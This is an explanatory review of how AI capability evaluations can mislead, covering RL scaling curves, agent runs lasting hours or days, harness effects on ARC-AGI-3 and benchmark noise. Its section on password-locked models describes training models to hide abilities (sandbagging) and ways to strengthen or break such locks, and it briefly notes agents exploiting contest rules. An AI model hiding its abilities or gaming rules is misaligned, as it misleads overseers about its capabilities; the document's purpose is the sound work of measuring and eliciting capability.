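Allowing longer answers and using larger batches each slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate. If the runs started from a pass rate of 30%, the fitted curve for longer answers crosses the standard one at about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the curve for larger batches crosses it at about 38,000. With a starting rate of 10%, the curve for longer answers would not cross until about 45,000. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe would be about 7 points ahead of the one with longer answers, so a developer who tested both for that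 long and then trained the winner for 100,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the worse recipe.

Scout, the larger model, improved faster than the smaller one and had a higher performance ceiling. It passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This was the study's only comparison between models. The cases in which an early leader was later overtaken came from different ways of training the same model.

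The pass rate on held-out problems measures performance on problems similar to the training problems. In runs with small batches, it was still rising when scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving, so whether the model seemed to have reached its limit depended on which problems were used. The pass rate is also an average over single attempts, so it can rise while the model loses rare solutions, as in the training run by Yue and colleagues where pass@256 fell.

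### Predicting the end of a run

Khatri and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the first part of a run and then continuing the training. For their largest run, they fitted it to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the curve up to 100,000. The measured points followed the prediction closely. The partial fit gave an asymptote of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. For Scout, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the curve up to 45,000, and the measured points again followed the prediction closely.

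These predictions were easier than the amounts of compute suggest. According to its fitted curve, the largest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half could add at most about 3 points to the pass rate, whatever its starting value. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when the prediction began. The tests are good evidence that the recipe stayed stable and that the curves flattened as expected, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict the ceiling from a run that had made only a third of its total gain.

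The choice of formula mattered even with this much data. When the researchers fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to the largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered this to 0.74. Their S-shaped curve gave 0.645 from both starting points. The two formulas are nearly identical when C is much larger than Cmid, so the early points caused the power law's error, and it gave the right asymptote only when fitted to late points.

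Unstable training recipes are harder to predict. One based on GRPO broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit and were cut off. At the standard batch size, training typically deteriorated once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off, and it didn't recover by itself. A curve fitted before the breakdown predicts a ceiling that the recipe never reaches. The share of cut-off answers was a useful warning of instability, so it is worth reporting alongside the scores.

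### How often learning curves cross

Khatri and colleagues compared too few recipes to say how common crossings are. Older machine learning research has larger counts, but for a different kind of curve, one that plots a method's performance against the number of training examples.

Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, a simple method, with decision trees, a more complex one. The two methods' learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and decision trees ahead on large ones. In another comparison, between logistic regression and naive Bayes, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. The combined rate is 22 of 51, or 43%. The true rate for these pairs could be higher because some curves may cross only at sample sizes larger than the datasets allowed. But the rate for two methods picked at random could be much lower.

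*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) contains learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. On a carefully selected group of 72 datasets, about 14% of the curves either became significantly worse with more data at some point or violated diminishing returns. A few methods produced most of these curves. Some of the neural networks' sudden declines were artefacts of how the software split the data into batches. At certain training set sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted training. Rescaling the inputs removed these declines.

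The researchers also tested how crossings affect successive halving, the procedure that drops weak candidates early. They compared five methods whose curves rarely cross with five whose curves often do. In the first group, the procedure almost always chose the best or second-best method. In the second, it did so less often, and the result depended heavily on how early the eliminations began. When they began at 16 training examples, the procedure chose neither of the top two methods in about 80% of cases, compared with 60% for a random pick, because the methods that eventually performed best tended to start badly. Starting at 59 examples reduced the problem considerably.

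The result is poor partly because Yan and colleagues built the group from methods that often cross. It still shows that the base rate of crossings depends on which candidates are compared and how early.

There are several reasons not to apply these rates to frontier models. The curves show the effect of more training data on small tables, whereas questions about frontier models usually concern more training or a longer run. Yan and colleagues used the methods' default settings, while AI developers tune theirs at great expense. Most frontier models are also variants of the same architecture, which might make crossings rarer than between methods as different as decision trees and logistic regression. Viering and Loog mention a claim that curves in deep learning don't cross at all, though they suspect there are exceptions. The ScaleRL results show that crossings can happen even when the starting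 model is identical, so a common architecture doesn't rule them out. Both 43% and zero would therefore be poor starting estimates for two neighbours on a leaderboard.

### Models with a ceiling built in

In most experiments nobody knows the true ceiling or can check whether an elicitation method has reached it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model an ability and then training it to hide that ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes one way to do this. The researchers took answers to the same problems from a weak model and a strong one. They trained a third model to imitate the strong model's answers when a password appeared before and after the problem, and the weak model's answers otherwise.

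The default password was an ordinary sentence telling the model that the problem was special and to read it carefully. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish. This taught the model to respond to the correct password rather than to any odd addition. The locked model's score with the password is a known minimum for its ceiling, and its score without the password is the one it would get on an ordinary test. A tester who doesn't know the password can then try to raise the second score to the level of the first.

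According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), both prompting and further training easily recovered the hidden ability in early locked models. The paper argues that this success may only show that the lock was weak. The same methods might fail on a more capable model that hides its abilities better. The researchers therefore trained their own models in stages, with one stage to make them more resistant to prompting and another to further training.

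*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes another way to strengthen a lock, called circuit breaking. An ordinary lock trains only the model's output, while circuit breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. The researchers recovered part of a locked model's ability by writing the beginning of its answer for it, with no training and no worked examples. A tester who doesn't know the model's ceiling could mistake a partial recovery like this for a full one, because performance clearly improves and then levels off again.

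Fine-tuning on good answers can teach a model a new skill instead of uncovering a hidden one. One way to check is to give the same training to a comparable model that never had the hidden ability. If the locked model improves much faster, the training probably uncovered an existing skill. If both improve equally, it probably taught a new one. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know how good the model could become, since the model can reach the post-training score in either case.

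Results from locked models may not carry over to a model that trails on a public leaderboard. A locked model already has the full ability but hides it, so a little training may be enough to release it. In an ordinary model, the ability may be only half developed and might need much more training. On the other hand, nobody has trained the ordinary model to resist elicitation. These experiments are most useful for showing that a failed attempt to raise a score doesn't establish a low ceiling, because such attempts can fail even on models that researchers know have the ability.

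### Ceilings and pretraining compute

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. All later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is called post-training. Nobody can try every post-training method on a model, but developers have released thousands of post-trained versions of public models. The best of these give an idea of what a given amount of pretraining makes possible.

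Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing evaluations of such models and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They chose this 98th percentile over the highest score because a few extreme results would distort the maximum. The boundary is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute:

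q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, y0 is the level at very low compute, and y0 + L is the upper asymptote. Together, a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (mainly a test of knowledge), and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

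Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and measuring what share of models from the next period exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The main exception was mathematics, where later models exceeded the old boundary too often, especially those with the most pretraining compute. Taking compute into account helped moderately, lowering the standard measure of error for such estimates on later models by about 21% compared with a single constant boundary for each benchmark.

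The effect of post-training also depended on the task. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training could add little, but they were far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently. Ranking models before post-training would therefore sometimes have placed a model with more potential below one with less.

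In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues showed how far a supposed ceiling can move by estimating the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of the period their data cover.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Part of the rise may come from pretraining, because this analysis fixes the number of parameters but not the compute, and newer models of the same size have usually been trained on far more text. Even so, the early mathematics boundary was far below what small models can do, because it reflected the methods developers were using at the time. The researchers warn that an uncommon training recipe could consistently do better than their estimate.

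When the pretraining compute of two models is known, the boundary can help explain why one trails the other. For example, two models that each used 10^24 operations have the same estimated boundary of 56% on MMLU-Pro. If one scores 45% and the other 55%, the trailing model probably has room to catch up through better post-training. If the trailing model had instead used much less compute and already scored close to its own, lower boundary, it would probably need more pretraining or a new method to catch up. This comparison is less useful at the top of the rankings because many developers of frontier models don't publish their pretraining compute.

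### From heavily trained tasks to others

Developers have trained recent models intensively on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They have trained them less on messier tasks with no clear measure of success, such as running a small business or using a website designed for people. A model's score on these messier tasks may therefore be well below what the model could achieve with better elicitation.

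One argument puts a rough limit on this gap. Heavy reinforcement learning has probably brought out most of the easily reached ability on checkable tasks, at least for runs about as long as those in training. A cautious tester can then assume that better elicitation would raise the model's performance on messy tasks to the level it already reaches on checkable ones. If that level would not be alarming, the hidden potential isn't either. The model might not reach this level, and the argument leaves out what very large amounts of inference compute could add.

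The results on 13-billion-parameter models offer a partial test of the argument, although both benchmarks in the table are checkable. The mathematics boundary of 94% is a correct upper limit for MMLU-Pro, but it is 42 points above the actual MMLU-Pro boundary of 52%. If a tester had instead used MMLU-Pro to set an upper limit for mathematics, that limit would have been 42 points too low. The argument requires that training has already brought out nearly everything the model can do on the reference task, and that the target task is at least as hard. Percentages from different benchmarks can't show which task is harder, because scoring 50% on one may be much more difficult than scoring 90% on another. Time horizons would be a better common scale.

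The score on the reference task can also keep rising. Mathematics is among the most heavily trained subjects, but its fitted ceiling still rose when Khatri and colleagues changed the precision of one layer. A limit based on today's score would therefore need a margin for improvements in training. The limit could also fail if a model is unusually good at a narrow skill, or if it hides its ability on both kinds of task.

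The argument is more useful for comparing two models. If model B matches model A on coding and mathematics but trails on messy office tasks, poor elicitation could plausibly explain the gap, and more training on such tasks might close it. B may instead have had so much training on coding and mathematics that its scores there exaggerate its general ability. Fine-tuning both models on the same sample of office tasks and testing them on new ones would help distinguish these explanations. If B trails on every kind of task after comparable training, a lower ceiling becomes more likely.

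## Agent runs lasting hours or days

A model that starts slowly can overtake a faster one if the run is long enough. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models an hour for each of 85 hard tasks in scientific software, such as programs that simulate plasmas or ocean currents. The agents had to repair defective code in 52 tasks and write a missing part in the other 33, and their results had to match a hidden reference within set tolerances. After ten minutes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes.

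Geng and colleagues also report how much each model gained in the last 40 minutes. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives the scores at 20 minutes.

| Model | 20 minutes (%) | 60 minutes (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.6 | 64.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.1 | 63.1 | 2.0 |

Qwen3.8 Max gained 30.2 points over the same 40 minutes and finished below 40%, so a run stopped at 20 minutes would have solved less than 10% of the tasks.

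The evidence that Fable caught up with Astra is much stronger than the evidence that it finished ahead. Astra led by about 20 tasks at ten minutes, while Fable led by three or four at the end. Fable also attempted each task only once, so the final order could easily be due to luck.

Slow servers don't explain Fable's late start, because Fable generated tokens faster than Astra. Fable averaged 85,700 output tokens and 16.8 minutes per task, or about 5,100 tokens a minute, while Astra averaged 13,900 tokens and 9.4 minutes, or about 1,500 a minute. Fable wrote six times as many tokens, so its start would look even slower on a curve plotted against tokens. The two models may also have run in different harnesses, because Geng and colleagues used Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI, depending on the model.

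A longer limit would probably not help Astra much. Its runs averaged 9.4 minutes, so at most 16% can have lasted the full hour. Astra failed 37% of the tasks, so more than half of its failures must have ended before time ran out. Geng and colleagues reviewed the run records of Astra and Fable and attributed most failures to a mismatch with the conventions of the reference solution. Some of these conventions are not stated in the code, so a hint about them might raise the score more than another hour would.

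### Reading a short budget off a long run

Geng and colleagues drew their curves by noting when each success came in completed one-hour runs, rather than running the agents again with limits of ten or thirty minutes. The two methods give the same results, apart from chance variation, only if a shorter limit doesn't change what the agent does before the cut-off. An agent that doesn't know about the limit will behave the same way, but one that knows it has ten minutes may choose a simpler fix, skip some checks or submit sooner.

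Fable's 25.9% comes from a curve drawn from the one-hour run, so it could understate what Fable can do when it has to finish in ten minutes. If an agent has a correct repair after eight minutes and tests it for another seven, the curve shows the success at fifteen minutes. With a ten-minute limit, the agent might have submitted at eight. Hurrying could also lower the score if the agent skipped tests that would have caught an error. With assigned limits, the crossing could therefore come earlier or later than 31 minutes. The token curves of McFadyen and colleagues also come from completed runs, so the same caution applies to them.

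Cut-off runs cause a different problem in training. Geng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on scientific repairs. At first, a run that hit its limit earned zero, like a wrong repair. If other runs in its group had succeeded, the update made everything the model wrote in the cut-off run less likely. The penalty fell mainly on long attempts at hard repairs, and the model learned to write less per turn. More runs then reached the limit on turns, and the average reward eventually fell below its starting value. They fixed this by keeping the cut-off runs in the group average but not updating the model on them. In one of two environments, the share of cut-off runs then fell from 39.5% to 6.6%, and the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857.

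### The same two companies' models over 24 hours

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) found a similar crossing on 29 machine learning research tasks. Agents worked for 24 hours and could submit as often as they liked. They saw a validation score after each submission, but the ranking used scores on hidden test data. According to the fitted curves, Astra led for about the first three hours and Fable 5.1 led after that. Both ran in the same harness, Terminus 2, so a difference in harnesses can't explain the crossing, though Terminus 2 may suit one model better.

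The benchmark's main measure is the average hidden-test score over the whole run, so it rewards early progress. On this measure, Fable took the lead only at about hour 22, and narrowly. Such a delay is normal, because a model that overtakes its rival still has to make up for the hours it spent behind. In the earlier example, model A's score levels off at 60 and model B's at 80. B's score passes A's at 8 hours, but its average doesn't pass A's until about 19 hours. A leaderboard based on this average can therefore rank a model below one it overtook hours earlier.

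Bespoke Labs also condensed the lessons of long runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to a model starting a short run of 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average score from 0.441 to 0.547, about 70% of the way to its full-run score of 0.592. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 0.403 to 0.447, almost its full-run score of 0.449. A model that scores poorly in a short run may therefore be able to carry out a better solution but not have thought of it yet.

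### Several days on one problem

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors and no internet access. The agents worked on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model more efficiently. They had to reach a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible, starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600.

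To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds. A program then checked whether the average result beat the target by a set margin. A recipe with no real improvement would pass this check by luck about once in a thousand claims. The table shows some results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where fewer steps are better.

| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Steps at the end | Days |
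|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,214 | 3,214 | 1.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 |

The last column almost certainly gives the length of each run rather than the time at which the agent set its record. Terra and three other models had set their final records by 24 hours, but the column lists 1.1 to 1.6 days for them. The table therefore doesn't show when each record came or whether the agent was still improving when the run ended.

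Fable 5 and Opus 5 led both at 24 hours and at the end. Opus 4.8 trailed Sol by 20 steps and Sol Pro by 80 at 24 hours, but finished 24 ahead of Sol and 40 ahead of Sol Pro. It overtook Sol despite running for only three days to Sol's six. Since a run's best result can't get worse with time, Opus 4.8 was already ahead of Sol at three days.

Luck is a more serious problem. Two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart at 24 hours. If results are roughly normal, a single run has a standard deviation of 48 steps, and two runs of one model would differ by 80 steps or more about a quarter of the time. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Sol at 24 hours is well within this range. Even the 80-step gap to Sol Pro could be luck, though that is less likely if both figures are the best of several runs. The final gaps are also smaller than 54 steps, so these two crossings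 are weak evidence about the models.

Kimi K3 provides better evidence. In the Prime Agent harness, it trailed Sol Pro by 25 steps at 24 hours, which is close to a tie, and finished 128 steps ahead after running for about as long. In its other harness, Kimi Code, it also started slightly behind Sol Pro and finished 84 steps ahead. Nobody could have predicted such a gap from the 24-hour scores. But the two Kimi runs ended 44 steps apart, so a different harness or random start can change the result by more than the final margin between Opus 4.8 and Sol Pro.

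The way Prime Intellect chose which runs to continue also affects the comparison. It started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the best one, and only if it looked promising. With a standard deviation of 48 steps, the best of three runs would on average be about 40 steps better than a typical run, and the best of ten about 74 steps better. Models averaged 8.5 runs each, and those with more runs probably had an advantage.

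This selection can also create apparent crossings. A model that leads at 24 hours because of a lucky early find has already used up part of its possible gain, so it will seem to slow down. The procedure can discard a slow starter, as successive halving can.

Among the 17 combinations of model and harness with both a 24-hour and a final result, 16 of the 133 pairs without ties (12%) swapped order after 24 hours. Some of these swaps provide little evidence about the models. Qwen3.8 Max trailed Terra by 11 steps at 24 hours and finished 94 ahead, but Terra's run ended only a few hours after the 24-hour mark, while Qwen's continued for most of another day, so Terra's ceiling is unknown. By contrast, Muse Spark 1.1 gained only 8 steps in 2.7 further days, which is good evidence of a plateau under this protocol.

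Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 is hard to interpret because Fable's run was three times as long. At 24 hours, Fable led by 35 steps, which was within the noise.

### Habits of the runs that kept improving

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models tried similar ideas and that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed mainly in how they tested those ideas. Weaker ones often abandoned a whole family of methods after one trial, or dismissed an idea because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalisation step because of its own scaling bugs.

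Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three random seeds and ran all eight only when the result seemed likely to pass. They also retested ideas that had failed, because an idea that doesn't help one recipe may help another. After the recipe changed, Opus 5 revisited a setting it had already tuned, which led to a record. Fable tested pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helpful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Kimi removed two parts of an earlier record recipe after a later change had made them useless.

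Measuring noise helped agents decide which results to trust. Prime Intellect deliberately left some of this work to the agents and says the noise estimate it gave them was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the table. In 42 runs, the agent also found that the same recipe gives slightly different results even with the same seed. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect a smaller improvement with the same compute by comparing two recipes on one seed.

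Nobody assigned these habits at random, so they may cause success or just be another sign of a strong model. Bespoke Labs' data have the same limitation. In a sample of 200 research rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing beyond tuning an existing method's settings in 55.5% of rounds, compared with 27.5% for Astra and about 7% for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the score, so trying more often didn't seem to help. A tester could check whether the habits matter by adding them to a weaker model's instructions. If the model then kept improving for longer, its earlier plateau would have been partly a failure of elicitation.

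### RE-Bench and curves that did not bend

Early long-run tests compared agents with people. *RE-Bench*, which METR introduced in 2024, includes seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks and results from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. It tested agents built on models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts narrowly overtook them at eight hours and scored twice as high when each side had 32 hours in total, divided among separate attempts.

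The score ratio at 32 hours is not the ratio of ceilings, though, and the agents' scores were still rising. According to Joel Becker's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (2026), METR's staff thought the tasks were far beyond the models. When the first graphs showed steady improvement with more samples, everyone expected the curves to flatten soon. They seemed to level slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but more data showed that they kept rising without flattening.

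These curves plot the best result against the number of independent attempts. Becker acknowledges that a single attempt usually plateaus over time. He argues that this matters little on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their scores while they work, so a harness could run many short attempts in sequence and keep the best one. On tasks with no visible score, someone would still have to pick the right attempt.

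A curve of this kind can keep rising even if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, but the curve flattens only slightly, which is easy to miss in noisy data. If very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution, the curve can be straight on a logarithmic axis. A curve that doesn't flatten is therefore evidence about how often an agent gets an exceptional result, but it doesn't show that a single run could keep improving.

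Becker suspects that runs on other benchmarks also end too soon. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to train a model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, though this could be partly because agents continue when their work is going well. On WeirdML, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take a person hours. Becker expects larger budgets to raise scores but reports no new tests of this, and says METR doesn't yet know which tasks benefit from more tokens. He thinks the most likely candidates are large software projects that can be divided into parts, and experiments in which an agent can try many cheap options.

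### The budget at which people overtake agents

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to summarise such comparisons in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. If G(x) is the agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars, and a 1% improvement by people costs c dollars, the horizon H satisfies

G(H) = H / c

Below H, the agent achieves more than people for the same money, and above it less. The curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only certain kinds of improvement soon picks those and runs out, so running it twice does not double the gain. Its gains approach an asymptote that more money cannot raise. An agent that found new kinds of improvement as fast as people do would have no horizon.

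METR tried the measure on the usual form of the nanoGPT speedrun, which aims to shorten training time. Interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates from the code suggested that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. METR valued this work at $150 an hour, or roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve a record of about 86 seconds. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, partly because the agents had continuous access to 32 graphics processors and probably used them inefficiently.

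The agents' own best-so-far curves overstated their progress. When METR remeasured every claimed improvement at least 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of zero. This is a common risk when an agent tries many variants. GPT-5.5 produced about 650, and even if none of them had made any difference, the best single noisy measurement would be about 3.1 standard deviations better than average. A rising best-so-far curve is weak evidence of progress until someone repeats the measurements.

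The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The table shows METR's horizons for the two best models under three assumptions, with the agent's improvement at each horizon, calculated as H / c.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
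| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

METR says the ranking stays roughly the same, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead under the cheapest assumption and Opus 4.8 under the other two. The percentages also show part of each agent's performance curve. GPT-5.5 had improved the record by 0.92% after $2,300 and by only 0.94% after $9,400, so it had almost stopped improving. Opus 4.8 levelled off about half a percentage point higher. Opus 4.8's horizon of $14,400 exceeds the $10,000 budget and seems to be based on the assumption that its curve stays flat.

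Inefficient experiments probably had little effect on where these curves levelled off. METR expects a better harness to achieve the same gains for less money without raising the maximum much. That would reduce the equivalent of tmid but leave Smax almost unchanged. METR did not test this, and a harness that encouraged more ambitious ideas might raise the maximum too.

The agents also had less easy progress left to make because the record they tried to beat already included some improvements made by AI. Some of their gains were useful only under the exact rules of the contest. One agent stopped training at the first check that reached the target, and another froze part of the network just before the finish. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. If only those changes count, the improvements shrink to about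 0.9% and 0.5%.

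## Public evaluations where the test setup changed the result

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 99.9% in another. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to a human baseline.

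### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC Prize ran both tests itself, on the same hidden games and with the same scoring. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this hurts models that reason privately before each move, because the harness discarded that reasoning after every action and the model had to make sense of the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

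The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own context management. For Astra, it kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced long histories with summaries. ARC Prize tried both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
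|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain why Astra did better with no effort than with low effort in the Standard harness, but it can't explain why the adapter led by at least 35 points at all six effort levels.

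Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. But Astra's score came from the adapter, and Sol's came from the Standard harness. Astra's change of harness accounts for 37 points of the 92-point gap. The other 55 points separate the two models in the Standard harness, but they don't measure a difference in ceilings, because Sol also improves when it can remember its reasoning. On the public games, OpenAI found that retained reasoning and summaries raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Sol's 7.8% therefore shows little about how well it would do in the adapter.

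OpenAI's result led to another uneven comparison, this time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reported that OpenAI presented Sol's 38.3% as better than Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol had played the public games at maximum effort with its memory intact, while Opus 5 had played the hidden games in the Standard harness at only high effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 was tested only at high effort because the testing window was short. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

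Opus 5 may also have had a much higher ceiling than 30.2%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score with Opus 5 in a harness with tools. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and an outside company would normally have only the public games to test on. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that Opus 5 couldn't reach Astra's 99.9%.

A fairer comparison is between the two models at high effort in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. This lead of about 25 points is evidence that Astra is better at playing from its own notes, though the budgets may have differed. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize planned a maximum cost per game after that earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8,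 exceeded the cap. If that limit applied to Opus 5, it could have cut off some games that Astra had the budget to finish. ARC Prize also changed the Standard prompt at that time to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six models already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, even within the Standard harness.

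ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without naming the harness. It shows Astra at 99.95%, which must come from the adapter, and Opus 5 at 30.16%. By November 2026, five later models had scored above 96%. These scores don't show how Opus 5 or Sol would have done with an adapter, but they are so close to 100% that the benchmark can hardly rank the top models any more.

### Zeros on open mathematical problems

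Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a correct guess without a proof gets no credit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

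All five worked on the same problems with the same proof checker. According to Epoch AI (2026), each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The number of tokens available to each may have differed, because $300 buys more tokens from a cheaper model.

Two solved problems are very little evidence for a ranking. If all five models were equally able and a random one solved each problem, the same model would solve both one time in five. A model that scores zero could also have considerable ability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of five problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, it would score zero 59% of the time, but with ten attempts per problem it would solve 3.3 on average.

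Astra's results show how much extra spending can help. It reportedly solved five problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total. That is more than ten times the most a rival could spend on the scored test, which is capped at 68 × $300 = $20,400 per model. Comparing Astra's five solutions with its rivals' zeros would therefore confuse ability with spending. A fair test would give at least the strongest rival the same additional attempts and count its solutions.

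The rivals' scores of zero show that none of them could reliably solve any of these problems for $300, but are much weaker evidence about what they could do with larger budgets. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Those solutions will make later comparisons harder, because new models may have been trained on them. According to Epoch AI, every model it had evaluated by then had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of the solutions, so the solutions had not yet affected the scores.

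### How little ten runs establish

The main uncertainty in results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, is the small number of runs. The attack has 32 steps, and a run counts as a completion only if the model finishes all of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. An earlier saved version of Mythos had also completed three of ten. The models faced the same simulated network.

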